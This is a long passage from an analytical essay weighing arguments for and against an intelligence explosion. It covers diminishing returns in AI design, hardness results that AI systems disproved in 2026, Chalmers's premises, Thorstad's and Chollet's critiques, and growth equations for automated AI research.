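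The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that steeply rising difficulty rules out a hard takeoff. He draws an analogy with computational chemistry, where problems are still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Naam assumes that the difficulty of designing intelligence grows in a similar way.

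A reader of his blog, Paul Baumbart, turned the argument into a spreadsheet. A team with ability 1 builds an AI with ability 2. If the cost rises with the square of the ability, that took 4 units of work. The AI does twice as much work as the team in the same time, or 8 units, so its successor has an ability of √8, or 2.83. This is about 40 percent better than the first AI. The next gain is 19 percent, and the total never exceeds 4, twice the first AI's ability. (In an earlier version of the post, the successor was only 1.4 times as able as the human team, or 70 percent as able as its maker. Branwen objected that the AI could do better by copying itself.)

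The table applies Baumbart's rule to other assumptions about cost.

| Cost of designing ability I | First AI | Second | Third | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| I to the power 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2,048 |
| I to the power 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8 |
| I squared | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Exponential in I | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Naam is right that any power above 1 produces a ceiling in this model. But at a power of 1.1, the ceiling is about two thousand times the original team's ability, which would transform the world even though growth eventually stops. The outcome depends on the exponent, and we can't take it from the chemistry methods, because N there measures the size of a molecule. Only measurements of actual research can show how fast AI research gets harder.

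The model also assumes a fixed amount of computing hardware. Branwen points out that an AI that gets smaller gains from each unit of computation can use more units. Under the square law, doubling the hardware with each generation is enough to restore steady doubling, though someone would have to build that hardware. Growth would then be exponential, with no acceleration from one generation to the next.

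Naam also gives the example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those processors to help design the next ones. This loop helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration. It is weaker evidence about fully automated research, because Intel's engineers didn't become faster or more numerous each time the chips improved.

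Branwen's essay also answers the broader argument that machines could never do much better than people because so many real problems are computationally hard. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start, is a standard example of a hard problem, yet researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a tour of 1.9 million places that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Protein folding is one of Naam's own examples of a hard problem, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins approximately, without simulating the physics exactly.

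Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two machines with the same growth in running time can differ a thousandfold in speed. A speed-up of that size lets a machine handle inputs about 32 times as large on an n² problem but adds only about ten items on a 2ⁿ problem, where the approximations therefore matter much more.

Finally, Branwen argues that a small advantage can decide a contest. He compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. The rating formula gives the program about 94 percent of the points in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This is a good reply to the claim that slightly better machines would make little difference in business or war. It is a weak reply to Naam, because a research project has no opponent to beat, and being slightly better at research may only make the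 project slightly faster.

### The assumptions that fell in 2026

Many hardness results depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. In October 2026, AI systems disproved three of the best known.

The first concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI released a disproof of the hypothesis with a computer-checked version, and that Anthropic then released its own. The new algorithms replace n in the exponent with a constant times n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

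The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant, it is about 3 percent smaller than n for a million variables, but the real constants are enormous. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method and estimated that the improved version would still beat the best earlier ones only above about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

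Most of the theory built on the hypothesis needs only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out running times of 2 to the power nᶜ for any fixed c below 1, such as 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many of the old hardness results still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

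The other two assumptions concerned problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Theorists assumed that no algorithm could reduce either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered.

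These gains are tiny too. Even if the new 3SUM algorithm had no extra overhead, it would save less than 2 percent of the steps on a billion numbers. It would halve the work only when n reached 2¹²⁵⁰. For shortest paths, n would have to reach 2²⁰⁰⁰.

The results matter more for showing how weak the evidence for a supposed barrier can be. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reprints notes from two years earlier in which the main reason for believing the 3SUM assumption was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities, without success. A supposed barrier that rests mainly on human failure is a poor guide to what a different kind of researcher could do. One discovery can also affect many problems. Theorists had shown that 3SUM and shortest paths could both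 be converted into a problem about finding triangles in networks, and had taken this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard. Once Claude found a faster method for a version of it, the same conversions produced faster algorithms for all the linked problems.

People have so far been able to understand these discoveries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell posted a simpler disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of OpenAI's announcement. These examples fit Aaronson's view that people could understand a faster mind, although these systems may be far less capable than the ones he was considering.

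P versus NP is still open. In early October OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that these were under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI had given its system, and that none brought P versus NP any closer to being solved. AI has also proved new limits. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. OpenAI also reduced the exponent for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks, from about 2.371 to 2.25, and then proved that no arithmetic circuit, a method built from steps such as addition and multiplication, can do better.

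Worst-case limits are a weak guide to practice. Practical programs were solving 3-SAT problems with millions of variables while theorists still believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its disproof has not made those programs faster. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict that the new algorithm will never beat the standard practical method. They also say that, apart from codebreaking, we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP.

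### Chaos and the need to measure

Even a machine with unlimited computing power would need data about the world, and more intelligence could not recover details that nobody measured. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only ten doublings, or about 20 days, and another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement.

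It may also help with controlling processes that are hard to predict. Branwen quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A pilot who constantly corrects an aircraft's course doesn't need to predict every gust of wind. But control requires measurements and the means to act, and Genewein and colleagues note that both have limits. Acting can require moving matter, for example, which takes time and energy.

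Experiments also take time. Faster computers speed up research on systems that scientists can simulate accurately, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that this will be possible for many complex systems, including living organisms and economies. If they are right, a superintelligence studying those systems would have to wait for the results of real experiments. It could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but a study of whether a drug extends human life by ten years would still take many years. AI research is less limited by this, since most of its experiments are themselves computations.

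## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its philosophical critics

Good made the case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of his 1965 paper. His reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
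4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 follows from them, but it only compares the machine with human designers and leaves open whether the machine could design something better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that it should be able to. If people built the machine, it is one of the machines people can design, and a better designer than people should be able to design a better one.

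The main gap in the argument is between steps 3 and 4. Even if a machine can design a better one, the next improvement may be smaller or take longer. Machines with abilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 each improve on the one before, but if the gains keep halving, no machine reaches 2. And if every successor took twenty years to build, the result would not be an explosion, however large the improvements.

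Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, read Good's claim as mainly about how the explosion begins. They take him to mean that a human-level machine would soon become one well above that level, which requires only a few good steps. The gap matters more for anyone who expects the process to continue through many orders of magnitude.

### Chalmers's three premises

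Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
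3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a lack of interest in it.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually copy, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately isn't extendible either. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, is extendible because developers can improve the learning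 algorithm or train for longer.

Good's argument depends most on its third premise, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over enough generations to reach AI++.

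Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing. Chalmers shows that the argument needs only some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of it, as programming skill might. Other abilities would then explode only if they increased along with that one. He finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, although a very good designer might at least be able to create happy systems.

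Chalmers thought a lack of will was most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. He doubted that active prevention would succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

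Chalmers gave reasons to expect good returns from self-improvement but no way to estimate them. Yudkowsky (2013) made the size of these returns the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI could use its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms, which would make it more intelligent, and then repeat the process. Yudkowsky calls the yield from each round the return on cognitive reinvestment.

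He introduces the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor this average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

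Good's argument does not distinguish the yield of each round from the time each round takes. The uranium example shows why the difference matters, because growth with the same yield can be slow enough to supervise or far too fast to stop, depending on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky says he does not mean that minds behave like uranium.

He describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. A million units of work might yield 6 units of improvement (the base-10 logarithm of a million), and adding those 6 units to the work would raise the yield to only 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", the return is slightly above one, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth without any single system getting far ahead of the others. In an "intelligence explosion", the return is well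 above one and each round of improvement is short, because the AI can rewrite its software or take over existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. If better minds were exponentially harder to produce, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. His *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) adds an argument from brain size. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges it only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it needs. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years, so extra tissue must have become more valuable over that time, presumably because the brain's "software"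 was improving.

This is reasonable evidence that no steep barrier lay just below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because no hominid ever redesigned its own brain. Those brains changed through natural selection, and the changes that are hard to make that way may differ from those that are hard for an engineer. Yudkowsky, who calls his comparison of the intervals "incredibly oversimplified", argues that the missing feedback supports his view. People invented farming, science and computers with brains that they could not enlarge or speed up. He argues that an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, so it should improve faster than civilization has. That seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the return would be above one.

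### What grows when everything speeds up

In Solomonoff's model, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. This is strictly a speed explosion, because the machines think the same thoughts sooner. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent. Hutter (2012) works out the consequences in *Can Intelligence Explode?* by imagining a society of software minds in a simulated world and asking what happens when it gets more computing power.

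| What the extra power does | Effect inside the simulation | Effect seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the minds and their world equally | Nothing seems to change, except that the outside world slows down | Events move too fast to follow |
| Speeds up only the minds | More thought but less new information for each decision | Better-reasoned decisions |
| Speeds up only their surroundings | More information but less thought for each decision | Better-informed decisions |
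| Adds more minds at the same speed | No individual gets faster | More inventions a year, and perhaps a cleverer society |

In the first case, nobody inside has become more intelligent. People outside could not observe an explosion of intelligence either, because they would soon lose track of what was happening. Hutter suggests that the whole society might eventually look like random noise to them.

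More thinking now gets done in each year of outside time, which would matter a great deal to people outside, since they might receive a century of research in a year. If an intelligence explosion means that years of AI progress are compressed into months, greater speed can be enough to produce one. Hutter's distinction therefore matters less to whether a singularity could happen than to how strange the minds behind it would be.

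Faster thinking also makes outside delays feel longer, as the first row of the table shows. If a researcher thinks a thousand times as fast and an experiment in the outside world still takes three months, the wait feels like 250 years. As minds speed up, their progress depends more on the processes that have not sped up with them.

Hutter also notes that whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on how it is measured. If a chess program's score rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play, there is no explosion. But converting each score *I* to 1/(1 − *I*) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. The new score goes to infinity when the program reaches perfect play, although its moves are the same as before. Chalmers notes that a logarithmic scale does the opposite and makes an explosion disappear. A claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold therefore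 means little until someone says what the units measure.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect their intelligence to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He gives five reasons for doubt and then criticizes the arguments of Chalmers and of Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known.

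Thorstad begins by arguing that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, because very fast growth seldom lasts. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite by 2026. Near the end of 2026, it is a little more than eight billion.

One reply is that growth has sped up enormously before. Hutter cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years in the industrial era. Two precedents are not many, but they make a third jump less extraordinary. Thorstad has also chosen a demanding version of the hypothesis. He considers a doubling of intelligence every two years too slow for an explosion, because a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, but growth at that rate would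 still transform the world.

Next, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers find the easier ideas first, and the rest take longer for anyone to find, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem. Thorstad is right about this, but greater difficulty slows progress only if research effort fails to keep up with it. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, but Moore's law continued because companies kept adding researchers and money. Once AI does the research, progress in AI also increases research effort. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for a singularity already allow for falling productivity. Their proponents disagree with him about whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

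He argues that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and one slow step could delay the rest. This is a strong objection to growth through many orders of magnitude but a weak one to a large speed-up, since a tenfold gain would already be enormous. The slow share might also shrink as researchers found ways around it.

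Thorstad points out that transistors are approaching the size of atoms and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are reasons to expect slower progress in hardware. But physical limits on computation are still several orders of magnitude away, and better software can improve AI on existing chips.

His most original objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities used to track it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips increased 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If performance lags this far behind computing power, exponential growth in intelligence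 would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

Hutter's point about scales also applies here. In the chess rating system, a 400-point rating lead means that the stronger player can expect to score about ten times as much as the weaker one. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore improve exponentially. The same games show linear or exponential progress depending on the scale, and neither scale measures how good the program would be at designing its successor.

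So the objection exposes careless uses of the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show that an explosion would fizzle. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially and to explain why growth on that measure would bring the powers they predict. The most relevant candidate is the ability to do AI research, which Chalmers uses in the version of his argument that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. Its effects show up in how long a given advance takes.

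Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offer. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He writes that a relatively small difference in design ability led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since there were probably people more intelligent than Turing who could not have designed a computer. And Turing's machines did not go on to design anything. One such example can't support a claim of steady gains over dozens of generations.

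Bostrom's argument uses a simple ratio:

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumes that a more intelligent AI supplies proportionately more effort. Under that assumption, intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. To get a finite-time singularity, he also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says roughly matches past gains from Moore's law and better software.

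Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity shows, and that more transistors do not mean proportionately more intelligence. These objections defeat Bostrom's historical argument, and the record suggests that recalcitrance was rising. Bostrom also lists ways in which AI might improve quickly, such as learning from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason why such improvement would suddenly produce superintelligence. Language models have since learned from enormous collections of text and become very capable, but this took years.

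Defeating these arguments leaves the hypothesis without support from them, which is all that Thorstad claims. It doesn't establish that the returns are low.

### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, objects to the argument's idea of intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that intelligence develops together with a body, an environment and a culture. He compares improving an AI's "brain" alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output.

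Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialized for particular problems and never general. Aaronson found this use of the theorem deeply annoying and called the result trivial. The average includes worlds without patterns, where even a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. Our world has patterns, and some methods can exploit many more of them than others. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule that predicts coin tosses from the tosses so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it puts the chance of another head at about two-thirds. Because it works for a coin with any bias, it is more general than a rule that always answers 73 percent. A person who notices that heads and tails alternate is more general still.

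Chollet's argument from the environment is better. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long, and notes that children who grow up without human contact do not learn to speak. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have built a computer, because the knowledge and tools did not exist. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) likewise distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that can draw on tools and technology.

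Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot of it. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, but AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. He also argues that we can learn little about what is possible from differences between people, because all human brains have nearly the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no human could.

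The Go example doesn't apply to every field. The program had a perfect copy of its environment, since the rules of Go fit on a page and every game has a clear winner. Nothing similar exists for medicine or politics. AI research falls in between, because a computer can score many experiments automatically, but large ones take months and the right way to score them isn't always clear. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against an explosion in AI research than against the idea that such an explosion would make a machine good at everything.

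Chollet also appeals to history. Civilization has long improved itself by using tools to make better tools, yet he judges that physics advanced no faster from 1950 to 2000 than in the fifty years before. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview for the AI Podcast, he accepts that self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can go faster. But he says self-improvement doesn't usually explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

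Yudkowsky disputes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, pointing out that the world economy has done so. He broadly agrees that science has recently advanced linearly, but blames human bureaucracy without giving measurements. He also doubts that people are good at combining their thinking. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, and won. A single AI might likewise outdo a large research community. But an AI company would probably run many copies, which may also have trouble combining their work. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that loss and repetition will increase as developers put more agents and computing power into a problem.

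Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about how much thinking limits the pace of AI research. Chollet writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast and their computers stayed the same, but at most five times as fast if only the computers sped up a thousandfold. Neither had data, and philosophical argument cannot determine these numbers.

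Researchers can now try to measure the effect directly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a November 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld the most useful evidence from publication. Even if the estimate is right, a single doubling of speed could occur in a fizzle as well as in an explosion. Only in an explosion would the better models make the next doubling come sooner.

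## Growth equations for self-improving AI

Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Most recent models compare the two with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a scaling constant. For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700, so A had risen 700-fold on this measure.

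The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating.

The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises, so a team of constant size can't sustain exponential growth. If β is 0.5, the team's growth rate halves each time A quadruples. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, which is linear growth.

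Growth can stay exponential if the number of researchers keeps rising. The growth rate is constant when L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so if the number of researchers doubles every year, A settles into λ/β doublings a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

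### When AI does the research

If AI does all the research, the labour supply is L = C × A, where C is the computation available for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though this could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

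Replacing L with C × A in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The new exponent, p, combines two feedback loops. The 1 − β is the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries, and the λ comes from the larger AI workforce. (Ord writes p as r, which is easy to confuse with the ratio λ/β.)

If the amount of computation stays fixed, the growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). When λ is smaller than β, r and p are both below 1, and growth slows as A rises. When they are equal, growth is exponential. When λ is larger, r and p are both above 1, and growth speeds up as A rises. This is because doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which is enough for r further doublings of A.

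The equation also gives a date for the infinity. Let A start at 1, and write k for δ × C^λ, which is then the starting growth rate. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that point. Adding up these times from 1 to infinity gives, if λ is larger than β:

T = 1 ÷ (k × (λ − β))

Suppose A would double in a year if its initial growth rate stayed constant, so that k is 0.69. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, A reaches infinity after 2.9 years. The first doubling takes ten months, and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the previous one. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but A takes 5.8 years to reach infinity. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β determines how quickly.

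Chan and colleagues consider a case where the difference is 0.39, an average of published estimates. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. On the same assumptions, the infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total.

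That part of the calculation is not credible. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have tested such equations on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. The exponents may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues stress that progress can stop being self-sustaining, for example because people or chips become scarce.

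The derivation also holds C constant. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback loops through other research sectors and the wider economy, which can make explosive growth easier to reach.

### The models of Solomonoff and Moravec

Solomonoff (1985) used equations of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, ten years before Jones's paper. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and that its growth rate rises in proportion to the number of scientists, human and artificial. Money buys more artificial scientists, and they get cheaper as computing improves. The simple series of halving times in the opening section is a later retelling that leaves out the effect of spending.

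If each year's budget could buy a machine workforce equal to the entire human workforce at the starting price, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget. The model's main weakness is its assumption that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0).

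Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that the scientific workforce would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. In an afterthought, he argued that a machine twice as large would be more than twice as productive, because its parts could share ideas far better than people can by talking. This effect is the opposite of duplicated effort and would put λ above 1.

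In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec models a feedback loop in which computers produce knowledge and knowledge makes computers faster. The model has a finite-time singularity if speed rises exponentially with knowledge, and even if it rises only with the square of knowledge. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the cases in between. For any exponent p above 1, A becomes infinite in finite time, but that may be very far off. It takes 2 units of time when p is 1.5 and 100 when p is 1.01. A unit is the time A would take to grow 2.7-fold if it kept its initial percentage growth rate. An r only slightly above 1 is therefore a poor reason to expect an explosion soon.

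### Faster than exponential without an infinity

In all the equations of the form dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He replaces the power with any function f(A) that stays above zero, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time A takes to reach infinity from a starting value A₀ is then:

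T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, growth has a finite-time singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The table, adapted from his, leaves out constants, and T is the date of the singularity.

| Speed of improvement, f(A) | How A grows over time, roughly | Infinite at a date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A × log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A × (log A)² | e^(1/(T−t)) | Yes |
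| A^1.001 | 1/(T−t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(T−t) | Yes |

When the speed is A × log A, growth is doubly exponential, so A squares itself in each fixed period. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. This is far faster than any exponential, but A is still finite on every date.

Ord suggests that such growth might arise if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. With A researchers, total progress is then proportional to A × log A. Kurzweil also preferred this formula, because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. But the growth it describes falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord concedes that even a little duplicated effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could push growth out of that range.

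The integral covers the whole path to infinity, so measurements over a limited stretch cannot settle whether the path has a singularity. Finding that r is above 1 today would show only that fully automated research would accelerate under present conditions. Ord treats such a finding as limited evidence for an explosion.

### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery made all the AI researchers better at once. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, acknowledge that this is a simplification and that real progress comes in small steps. Ord argues that the steps matter. He uses "generation time" to mean the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps build.

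He compares the loop to a microphone standing 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well, but in AI, one round of the loop can take months or years.

A finite-time singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, or if it shrinks but never falls below some minimum. In either case, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For example, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² sends A from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If improvements instead arrive once per unit, with A² added each time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

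This can be hard to see from doubling times. In the example, A rises 43-fold between the third and fourth generations, so it doubles more than five times within one generation. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

Ord proves that a singularity requires two things. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the improvements must add up to infinity. Doing very well on one cannot make up for failing the other, as two of his examples show:

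- The *n*th generation takes 1/*n* as long as the first, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. The times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite total, so there is no singularity. But if A starts at 1, it is a number with 620 digits after only four generations.
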